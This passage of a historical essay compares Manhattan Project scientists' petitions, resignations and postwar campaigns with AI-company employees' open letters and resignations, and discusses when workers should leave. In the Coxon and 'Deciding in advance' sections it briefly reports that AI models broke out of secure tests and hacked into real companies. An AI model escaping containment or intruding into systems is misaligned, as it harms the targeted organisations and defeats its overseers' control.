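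Teller did not circulate the petition at Los Alamos. He said decades later that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by saying that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Oppenheimer had signed the Scientific Panel's advice to use the bomb less than three weeks before that conversation. Teller's account may be self-flattering, though, because he gave reasons of his own in a letter to Szilard that July. He wrote that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince everyone that another war would be fatal.

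Szilard gave the final petition to Compton on 19 July, with the signatures in a sealed envelope for whoever was authorised to open the president's mail. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, who sent it to Groves on 25 July, the same day the Army ordered the first bomb to be dropped as soon after 3 August as the weather allowed. Groves kept the petition until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office, where officials decided that "no useful purpose would be served" by sending it on to the White House. Truman was abroad or at sea until 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, and never saw it.

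### Why the advice failed

The advice and petitions failed partly because they came late. The Franck Report came ten days after the Interim Committee made its recommendation, and the petition reached Stimson's office a week after the order to bomb. But Bohr began more than a year before Hiroshima and talked to Roosevelt and Churchill in person, and he had no more success. In 1944 the two leaders could put off thinking about the arms race, and by July 1945 officials did not want to reopen their plans.

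Many historians doubt that there was a single "decision" to influence. Barton Bernstein argues that Truman inherited the assumption that the United States would use the bomb and saw no reason to question it. Groves described Truman's part as choosing not to interfere with existing plans. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, said in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Stimson never really wavered, although "one had to go through all the rigmarole of getting opinions". Groves had his own reasons for going ahead, telling the under secretary of war in March 1945 that flinching from using the bomb would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

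Still, people with enough authority could change the plan. Stimson took Kyoto off the target list because of its historical and cultural treasures. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman forbade dropping another atomic bomb without his express permission. So the scientists' main difficulty was getting a sympathetic hearing from someone with that authority.

The scientists' messages went through people who disagreed with them. Compton forwarded the Franck Report with a letter opposing it, then helped write the official reply. Groves held Szilard's petition for a week. Scientists who have used a channel like this believe they have been heard, so they may not look for another.

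Better access might not have been enough. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, sat on the Interim Committee and wrote to Stimson's office on 27 June. He wanted to warn Japan about the bomb two or three days before its use and to offer to let the country keep its emperor. He failed too, despite having the rank and access that Szilard lacked.

The scientists were also easy to dismiss because they disagreed with each other. The Scientific Panel could say truthfully that opinion was divided and then choose the side it preferred. Szilard told Compton that even the signers of his petition disagreed, and that some favoured using the bomb early. The signers also had little bargaining power, because the Met Lab had finished most of its work. Groves could have lost all 70 of them in July without delaying the bomb. He still needed the scientists at Los Alamos, but almost none of them protested.

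If Truman had read the petition, he could have told Szilard that he had done what it asked, because the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July and Japan's prime minister publicly dismissed them two days later. Szilard could have answered that the terms were hardly detailed, since they did not mention the emperor's future or the atomic bomb. But his compromise had left Truman with an easy reply that the stronger petition of 3 July would not have allowed.

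### Project Maven

AI employees have had one clear success, at Google in 2018. Google had a contract to help the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. After the contract became public, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

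The Google employees had advantages over the Met Lab scientists. Newspapers printed their letter within days, so Pichai couldn't ignore it without the public knowing. Google also needed researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, and the contract it gave up was worth very little to a company of its size.

The victory was limited and did not last. The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, including Palantir, so the protest changed Google's conduct without limiting the military's capabilities. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. Two executives explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Employees had less bargaining power by then. In 2024 Google had fired dozens of workers after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.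 An employer can withdraw a promise made under pressure once the pressure ends, unless employees get it written into a contract or a law.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six did not give their names. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. They asked the companies for four things:

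- an end to agreements that stop people criticising the company over risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- a culture that lets staff criticise the company openly
- no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed

Szilard had given a similar reason for speaking. He thought the public's ignorance of the bomb increased the scientists' responsibility, because only they could form an opinion. This reason applies only partly to AI, since anyone can read about its general risks and use the released models, and many people outside the developers can form an informed opinion on those subjects. But it applies fully when a company has tested a dangerous ability in a model it hasn't released, because its employees may be the only people who know about it.

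The letter's signers have since got some of what they wanted from California. The state's law on frontier models protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to state or federal authorities. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The letter's influence is hard to judge because legislators were already discussing protection for AI whistleblowers. The law does not meet the letter's fourth and most contentious request, which was to protect employees who go to the press. Even so, a worried employee in California now has a legal way to reach an official who isn't in charge of the project, which no one at the Met Lab had.

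### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026, asks for something closer to what Bohr wanted. It asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that people would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers fear that once AI does most AI research, its abilities could grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked for the means to slow down later and, as *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out, did not ask anyone to slow down now.

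The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day and later reached 1,386. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. In 1945 the scientific leaders, Compton and Oppenheimer, stood between the petitioners and the president, whereas today's leaders have signed the petition themselves and officials cannot claim they haven't seen it.

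A request that rival companies can all endorse is likely to be modest, though, and this one has no deadline and leaves open how much slowing might be needed and who would decide. Some signers could start the work without waiting for the US government. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the companies to begin designing ways to coordinate "even before the USG gets involved".

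The government has so far offered little that matches the letter's request. A few weeks before the letter, David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar", gave the main argument against slowing down. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts". Since the letter, the White House has produced the September accord, under which companies police themselves, and the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal agencies. Neither is an international effort to find ways of pacing AI research.

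Sacks's objection would be decisive against a request that the United States slow down alone. It is much weaker against this request, because an international effort is meant to find out whether China could slow down too, in a way each side can check. Developing the tools for those checks reduces the American lead very little, and the government can decline to use them if they don't work.

*Pacing the Frontier* came before the event its signers fear, so they have time that Szilard lacked. Bohr also acted early, though, and they could end up as he did, with a friendly hearing and no action. They have more bargaining power than the Met Lab scientists had, because their companies can't build the next models without them, but so far they have hardly used it. Employees at OpenAI and Google openly supported Anthropic in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, but *Pacing the Frontier* does not say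 what its signers would do if the government ignored them.

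## When should someone leave the work?

Scientists whose advice and petitions failed could still resign, but hardly any did. Joseph Rotblat, the usual example, left Los Alamos in December 1944. AI researchers have also resigned with public warnings about their employers, and in December 2026 disarmament campaigners urged those who remain to decide how far they will go. Rotblat's case is relevant to that decision because he joined for a reason that could stop applying, and he left after recognizing that it had.

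### Why Rotblat joined

Rotblat avoided the subject for decades, until the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pressed him for an article. In *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), he explained that he had seen early in 1939 that fission might make a bomb possible. "My first reflex was to put the whole thing out of my mind," he wrote (quoted in The Independent). That April he moved from Warsaw to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, but he kept worrying that German physicists would have the same idea.

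In August Rotblat went home to fetch his wife, Tola, and asked Ludwik Wertenstein, the physicist who had trained him, for advice. In a 1989 interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, Rotblat recalled that Wertenstein could find no mistake in the physics. Wertenstein would not tell him what to do, but said he would not do such work himself. Tola, who later died in the Holocaust, was recovering from appendicitis and could not travel, so Rotblat returned to Liverpool alone, days before Germany invaded Poland.

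The speed of Poland's defeat persuaded Rotblat to propose bomb research to Chadwick. He wanted a bomb only so that Britain could threaten to retaliate if Germany had one. Miller (2005), in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, quotes Rotblat as saying he never imagined using it, "not even against the Germans". Frisch and Peierls reached much the same position a few months later, without knowing about his work.

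### Why he left

An extract from the memoir, *Rotblat Account*, describes a dinner at the Chadwicks' house in Los Alamos in March 1944, where General Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat thought this betrayed an ally, since thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany.

In 1989 Rotblat remembered Groves calling this one purpose of the project, a much weaker statement, because a bomb could both deter Germany and intimidate the Soviet Union. But Rotblat probably understood Groves correctly. Groves told Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge, and had run the project on that basis.

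Rotblat stayed for another nine months. Bohr warned him about an arms race between East and West. Rotblat also saw how much labour and money the Americans needed, and doubted that Germany could match it in the middle of a war. *Joseph Rotblat*, a book about his life, quotes him as saying that he carried on unhappily because the Germans might still find a shortcut.

Rotblat remembered Chadwick telling him in October 1944 that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. The date surprised Rotblat's interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, because the Alsos mission's decisive evidence dates from November, but Rotblat was sure of it. If he was right, he acted on his superior's word before the best evidence arrived, and he heard it only because Chadwick saw intelligence that most people at Los Alamos did not.

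When Rotblat asked to leave, the security chief at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a thick file of allegations that Rotblat was a spy. He supposedly planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been visiting someone in Santa Fe for unrelated reasons. Chadwick had given him permission, but the visits broke a security rule. Agents had also invented conversations, but the dates they gave made these easy to disprove, and the security chief admitted that the file was worthless.

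He still made Rotblat hide his reason for going, so Rotblat said he was worried about Tola, which was true but not his main reason. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters vanished on the train between Washington and New York. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the spying accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964.

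### Was he the only one?

Most accounts of Rotblat call him the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. That is hard to prove, because he had to hide his reason, and anyone else who left for the same reason may have had to hide it too.

Rotblat's motives may have been mixed. His biographer, Brown (2025), writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances were "far more complicated than the moralistic account" in the memoir, "but no less noble". Chadwick thought Rotblat's return to Liverpool would help British physics, because Rotblat knew more about the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for nuclear experiments, than anyone then in England. Rotblat therefore had useful work waiting for him. He also answered to Chadwick and did not need Oppenheimer's permission to leave.

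These advantages made it easier for him to leave, but they don't weaken his reason for leaving. A colleague who had joined only because of Germany, and had no job to go to, had the same reason but would have lost more by acting on it.

Some physicists never joined. Lise Meitner turned down a place with the British mission in 1943, saying she would have nothing to do with a bomb. Franco Rasetti, who had worked with Fermi in Rome, refused to join the British and Canadian team in Montreal and later moved into palaeontology and botany. Rabi refused only in part. He stayed with his radar work but advised Los Alamos and watched the Trinity test.

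Meitner and Rasetti objected to making the weapon at all, so their objection held even in 1943, when the Allies did not know how far Germany had got and Rotblat thought they should build a bomb. An AI worker who thinks nobody should build superintelligence is in Meitner's position and can refuse without waiting for news about a rival.

### Why his colleagues stayed

The reason Rotblat heard most often for staying on the project was curiosity. Physicists wanted to find out whether their predictions were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off their objections until peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat ended, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these people were a minority and that most scientists were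 "not bothered by moral scruples".

That last judgement is harsh, and he was poorly placed to make it, since the security officers had stopped him from discussing the question with colleagues. But the scientists who wanted to wait for the Trinity test waited too long, because the Army ordered the first atomic attack nine days after it.

Robert Wilson tried to start the debate sooner. He led the cyclotron group, in which Rotblat had worked, and around the beginning of 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the impact of "the gadget", the laboratory's name for the bomb, on civilisation. Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of it, then came to the meeting and won the argument. As Wilson remembered it, Oppenheimer said the laboratory should continue because the founders of the United Nations, who were to meet in San Francisco in April, needed to know that such a weapon existed. Otherwise, he argued,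 they would design an organisation for keeping the peace without allowing for it. This convinced Wilson, and he went back to work.

The laboratory missed the deadline on which Oppenheimer's argument depended. Delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, nearly three weeks before the Trinity test, while the bomb was still secret. Germany had also surrendered by then, so Wilson had lost both his reason for joining and the argument that had persuaded him to stay.

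In a documentary made about 35 years later, Wilson said he would like to think that when Germany was defeated he would have stopped, thought it over carefully and walked away. He couldn't understand why he hadn't. He said the idea of leaving was "not in the air". He might have found it easier to consider if he had known why a member of his own group had left five months before Germany's defeat.

### Reasons to stay and reasons to go

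A worried worker may stay to influence decisions, because someone inside can object to a plan before it goes ahead, while an outsider often hears about it afterwards. The Met Lab scientists found that objecting early achieves little if the people in charge don't have to listen. After a year or two, a worker who stays for this reason should be able to name a decision he or she changed.

Some people have a better reason to stay because they work on safety. Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, and if he left, one fewer expert would be working on the danger he fears. Colleagues whose job is to make the models more capable can't give this reason. Even for him, it holds only if the research reduces the danger by more than it adds to it by encouraging Anthropic to go ahead.

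According to the replaceability argument, leaving or refusing changes nothing because someone else will do the work. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak openly about AI's dangers (eWeek, *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*). He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't.

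People often excuse staying by saying that someone else would do the work if they left, and add that their influence makes it safer. But if a replacement would do exactly the same things, staying doesn't make the work any safer. Both claims can be true only if a replacement would be as skilled but less cautious.

The philosopher Bernard Williams published a well-known objection to replaceability in 1973. In his example, George, a chemist who badly needs a job, can take one in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more eager chemist will take the job and advance the research faster. If only results mattered, George should obviously accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others will do if they refuse. This complicity argument has force, but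 it can't settle every case. If George could prevent an epidemic by taking the job, most people would want him to take it despite being complicit.

Rotblat's reason for leaving is harder to rebut. One overriding need had led him to agree to work he found abhorrent, and once that need was gone, he no longer had an excuse for doing it. That was true whether or not the project would continue without him.

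Leaving can also make a warning more believable, because the speaker has given something up to deliver it. The security officers kept Rotblat from using his resignation to warn anybody until after the war.

### One departure and sixty

How easily a company can replace researchers who leave depends partly on how many leave. Suppose 200 researchers do the critical work on a model and contribute equally. If one leaves, the company fills the post after three months with someone 90 percent as good. In the first year, it loses a quarter of a year's work while the post is empty and a tenth of the work over the other nine months, or about a third of a researcher-year in total.

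Now suppose that 60 leave together and the company can find only 20 people able to replace them. In this invented example, 40 jobs stay unfilled.

| | One person leaves | 60 people leave |
|---|---|---|
| Posts filled after three months | 1 | 20 |
| Posts left empty | 0 | 40 |
| Researcher-years lost in the first year | 0.325 | 46.5 |
| Share of the team's yearly work | 0.16% | 23% |
| Researcher-years lost per person leaving | 0.325 | 0.775 |

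The loss per person more than doubles because the company runs out of substitutes, which is also what workers rely on when they strike. Each of the 60 could truthfully say that leaving alone would hardly matter, even though leaving together would matter.

Timing also matters. When Rotblat left Los Alamos, the physicists had not yet solved implosion, the method the Nagasaki bomb used to compress plutonium with explosives. If the leading people on that problem had left with him, they might have delayed the plutonium bomb by months. They would have delayed the uranium bomb less, because its design was simpler and its completion depended mainly on getting uranium from Oak Ridge. By July 1945 a walkout would probably have been too late to stop either bomb.

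The first person to leave bears the full consequences and may find that nobody follows. A conditional promise lowers that risk. Each person agrees to leave if, say, 59 others do, and nobody has to leave until enough people have signed.

But even 60 departures from one company might only help its competitors. Anthropic used a version of the replaceability argument in February 2026, when it removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, as The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports. The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. To overcome this objection, a walkout would have to include employees of several companies, and of Chinese ones too if China is the worry. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* come from rival companies and are the nearest thing to such a coalition,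 but they signed without leaving their jobs.

The replaceability argument may also become stronger with time. *Pacing the Frontier* reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems did the work of the 40 people the company couldn't replace, its loss in the example would fall from 23 percent to about 3 percent. Researchers who might someday want to leave together therefore can't assume they will always be able to slow the work by leaving.

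### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, most of them at OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he kept his stake in OpenAI. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

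In a passage quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no other company to act responsibly. He did not accuse them of failing to see the danger. He thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans unless governments intervened or the companies slowed down together. He told Mills that colleagues sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead.

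He also told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Rotblat left after hearing a fact about Germany, whereas Coxon left because of a forecast about his employer, which his colleagues could reasonably dispute. But Coxon had a good reason not to wait for proof, because if a company cuts a corner while building superintelligence, there may be no time to object afterwards.

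Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and got much less attention. Lichtenberg (2026) examines why in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views after five days, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's post when he left OpenAI in 2024. In paddo's view, Coxon's post spread because senior people agreed with it. Hubinger said Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, who runs another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

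This explanation is plausible, though AI systems had also broken into real companies that summer, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that company heads increased public attention further by calling for a slowdown. Coxon's warning also owed much of its force to people who had not left. Hubinger and Marks, for example, could confirm his account with authority because they still worked at Anthropic.

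Fortune (2026) criticised Coxon for not saying what should be done. He did suggest, in a post quoted by paddo, that the answer might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In any case, someone who reports a danger doesn't need a complete remedy for it. Sceptics also noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* had quoted him 18 minutes before his first post. That shows he planned the announcement with the press, but it doesn't affect whether he was right.

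It is harder to say what Coxon achieved. On 13 September paddo wrote that Amodei's agreement had "cost nothing and changed nothing". Anthropic did give something up when it later delayed training, but Coxon may have had nothing to do with the delay.

### Deciding in advance

The disarmament campaigners Ira Helfand and Philip Webber addressed an open letter to engineers and researchers at frontier AI companies on 8 December 2026. The Nation's page on Webber, *Philip Webber* (2026), lists support from more than 40 leaders of organisations that include Pugwash, the scientists' movement that Rotblat helped to found. Helfand and Webber urge staff "to draw a line before their leverage disappears". An automated Chinese news summary, DoNews' *诺奖得主及反核组织呼吁AI从业者设立研发红线* (2026), reports that they want researchers to speak out or resign if AI systems threaten human control.

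Helfand and Webber are right to worry about timing, because employees can lose their bargaining power, as the Met Lab scientists did. But a threat to human control is difficult for employees to recognise. Marks has pointed out that models from several developers broke out of secure tests and hacked into real companies, while Hubinger considers the risk from current models low. Two employees could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether AI had begun to threaten human control.

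Workers can get a clearer idea of when to leave by asking what news would remove their own reason for doing the work. Joseph Rotblat lost his reason when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project.

| Reason for joining | News that would end it |
|---|---|
| A worse actor will otherwise win the race | The rival stops, falls far behind, or joins an agreement that each side can check |
| A careful company makes the others more careful | The company gives up its safeguards because its rivals lack them |
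| Safety research will be ready in time | The company lets AI take over its research without a method for controlling the results |

China is unlikely to drop out of AI as Germany dropped out of the race for the bomb. Someone who joined to keep China from winning has to decide how large a lead is enough, or they will always have that reason to stay. Those who joined Anthropic because it was the careful company arguably should have reconsidered when it withdrew the pledge. They may find Anthropic's argument for withdrawing it convincing, but anyone who had written down beforehand that they joined because of the pledge would at least have had to examine that argument.

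A few Manhattan Project scientists set conditions. Bacher promised to resign if the Army took over Los Alamos, which was a good condition because anyone could see whether that had happened. Franck joined the Met Lab on the understanding that he could present his views on using the bomb to someone at the highest level. Compton took him to Washington with the Franck Report in June 1945, but they didn't get to see Stimson. Franck had not said what he would do if he didn't get a hearing.

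Wilson regretted never stopping to think, and a condition set in advance would have helped him do so. He could still have decided to stay. New reasons for continuing can be good ones, and many of his colleagues sincerely believed that ending the war with Japan justified going on. They could have tested that belief by asking whether they would have joined for that reason alone. Rotblat, who was not a pacifist, couldn't promise that he would behave differently in another war, because moral ideas "seem to get thrown overboard once military action starts". He concluded that people should prevent such situations from arising, but his doubt is also a good reason to make the decision before the pressure begins.

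A written condition for leaving should include a date, because an employer can withhold the news that would trigger it, as the Army withheld the Alsos findings from Los Alamos. It also helps to give a copy to somebody outside the company who will ask about it on that date. If 60 researchers write down the same condition, they will all have to decide at the same time, when their leaving would have the most effect. An employer who knew about the condition would have a reason to avoid triggering it, or to get rid of the researchers who wrote it.

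## What did the scientists' campaigns after the war achieve?

Few of the bomb's makers protested or resigned before Hiroshima. Afterwards, thousands of them became politically active, since they could now talk publicly about what they had built. They helped win a law that put civilians in charge of atomic energy in the United States, but failed to get international control. Historians still dispute how much they contributed to the 1963 treaty that restricted nuclear tests. Truman overruled the scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb, and officials later held that advice against Oppenheimer.

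### The fight for civilian control

In October 1945 Congressman Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted. It would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, and military officers could have held these posts. Scientists who broke its security rules would have risked ten years in prison. May's committee held one day of hearings, with only supporters testifying.

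Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence wanted a law quickly and sent a telegram endorsing the bill. Many people who had worked under them were furious. Herbert Anderson, a Met Lab physicist, wrote that he thought the leaders had been duped, and added, "The war is won, let us be free again!"

Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos had already formed associations. In November these joined to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. Its members went to Washington, explained fission to congressmen and reporters, and found allies in churches, unions and women's groups. In December two Chicago scientists, Eugene Rabinowitch and Hyman Goldsmith, started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to continue the argument in print. Protests also made May hold a second day of hearings, at which Szilard spoke against the bill.

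Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a rival bill that called for full-time civilian commissioners. Truman backed it and signed it into law as the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946.

Hansen's essay in The Atlantic fairly credits the scientists with rallying support for the act. But Truman's staff had objected to the May-Johnson bill for a different reason, that a president could hardly control or dismiss its commission. McMahon, a new senator, also wanted to run a committee of his own. The scientists probably mattered most by delaying the bill with their protests, since the House might otherwise have passed it before its opponents in Washington had organised.

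The final law was also harsher than the scientists had hoped. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress tightened the secrecy rules. The act made all information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and allowed the death penalty for some who betrayed it. It required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of everyone with access. Civilian control did not lead to fewer bombs either, as the new Atomic Energy Commission built an arsenal that passed 30,000 warheads in the 1960s.

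### The failure of international control

Early in 1946 the State Department asked a small board to work out how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a government electricity company in Tennessee, chaired it, and Oppenheimer supplied most of the ideas. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, adopted the result, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It argued as follows:

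1. A promise not to make bombs is not enough, because plants that produce nuclear fuel for peaceful use can also produce material for weapons.
2. Inspectors could not reliably police such plants if rival countries owned and ran them. The inspectors would always know less than the people they were watching.
3. An international authority should therefore own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself, leaving only safe work to individual countries.
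4. The authority should spread its plants around the world. A country that seized the ones on its territory would give everyone else a clear warning, and time to respond with plants of their own.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations (UN). Baruch added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union replied five days later with its own plan.

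| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority | An international authority | Each country |
| What happens to violators | Other countries get a warning and respond | Punishment without a veto | Each country punishes its own offenders |
| When the US gives up its bombs | In stages, on a timetable left open | Once controls are working | Within three months |

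On 30 December a UN commission approved the Baruch plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan's chances of adoption. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor five days earlier.

Oppenheimer said later that he gave up hope on the day he heard of Baruch's appointment. Baruch's veto clause gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse. But Stalin would probably have refused the original plan too, because it would have let foreigners into his mines and plants while only the Americans had bombs. Ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build his own. The scientists deserve the credit for a plan that took cheating seriously, and the two governments are responsible for its failure. The plan also came too late to test Bohr's belief that an offer made before Hiroshima might have worked.

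### Pugwash and the test ban

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Einstein had signed shortly before he died. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. The eleven signatories included Rotblat; Joliot-Curie, who had refused to keep his results secret in 1939; and Bridgman, who had worried about igniting the atmosphere.

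A rich industrialist paid for the first meeting, which took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village. Twenty-two people came from both sides of the Cold War. The Pugwash conferences that followed were private, so scientists with government contacts could try out ideas without committing anybody. Rotblat ran the organisation for 16 years and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with it in 1995.

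Supporters often credit Pugwash with helping to bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Their best evidence is a proposal from its London conference in September 1962. Soviet and American scientists suggested placing sealed, automatic earthquake detectors in each country to reveal secret underground tests. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three of them. But he and President John F. Kennedy couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow alongside the detectors, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect without equipment on the other's soil. The idea most clearly traceable to Pugwash was therefore designed for a broader ban than the one the two governments signed. The meetings may also have helped officials to trust each other's technical claims, but that is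 much harder to show.

Other people and events added to the pressure for a test ban. In 1954 fallout from an American test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and parents later learned that radioactive strontium was turning up in milk. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. The 1963 treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and the United States carried out more tests after it than before.

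Hansen goes further and thinks the atomic scientists' efforts helped prevent any use of nuclear weapons in war after the bombings of Japan. They may have, but fear of retaliation would also explain much of that record, and so would luck.

### Göttingen

In April 1957 West German Chancellor Konrad Adenauer described small nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. Eighteen of the country's leading nuclear scientists replied publicly on 12 April with the Göttingen Declaration. They wrote that West Germany would protect itself best by giving up nuclear weapons of every kind, and that none of them would help make, test or use one.

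Six of the eighteen signatories, including Hahn, Heisenberg and Weizsäcker, had been prisoners at Farm Hall. In 1945 Weizsäcker had suggested, after the fact, that German physicists had not wanted to build a bomb. In 1957 he made a public commitment in advance not to help build one.

The declaration helped to start a mass protest movement, but Adenauer won that September's election with an absolute majority. The following March, parliament voted to give the army weapons that could carry nuclear warheads, which stayed under American control. West Germany never built a bomb, but it had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make one. That promise explains the outcome better than the refusal of the eighteen scientists, whom nobody had asked to work on a bomb.

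It was still a better refusal than most wartime scientists managed, because the eighteen signed together and acted before the government needed them. AI developers could also jointly refuse to build a system before anyone asks them to.

### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, Teller, Lawrence and their allies in Congress and the military called for an urgent programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In October the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee of outside experts, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to pursue such a programme.

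All eight members present advised against the hydrogen bomb programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide", because its power had no limit and any use would kill huge numbers of civilians. They thought the United States could deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb with the atomic bombs it already had. The other two, Fermi and Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing" and wanted to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. Such a pledge would have needed few inspectors, since other countries could detect a test from far away.

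Truman met his three senior advisers on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build one, they said yes, and the meeting was over in about seven minutes. He told the public that work would go ahead. The United States tested its first full hydrogen device, about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

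Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon and later became a dissident, thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or stupidity. If he was right, the pledge would have failed, but that wouldn't refute the view of the six members who thought the country would be safe without the bomb even if Stalin built one.

The committee could not put this argument to voters because its report was secret. Bethe and eleven other physicists appealed to the public a few days after Truman's announcement, but by then they could ask only for a promise not to use the bomb first, which they did not get.

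### The case against Oppenheimer

The government had been investigating scientists' loyalty since 1947. In 1948 a congressional committee called Edward Condon one of the weakest links in atomic security, though nobody ever proved anything against him. Condon had once resigned from Los Alamos over its security rules. Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist, lost his university post in 1949 after admitting that he had been a Communist.

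In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Dwight Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. That December Kenneth Nichols, formerly Groves's deputy and now general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, sent Oppenheimer a list of 24 charges. Twenty-three concerned his left-wing friends and relatives, his donations, and false statements he had made about them. The last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and kept opposing it after Truman's decision.

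A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. The FBI had been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and the lawyers couldn't see much of the secret evidence. Teller testified that he would feel safer if public matters were in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission upheld the decision 4–1 on 29 June, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway.

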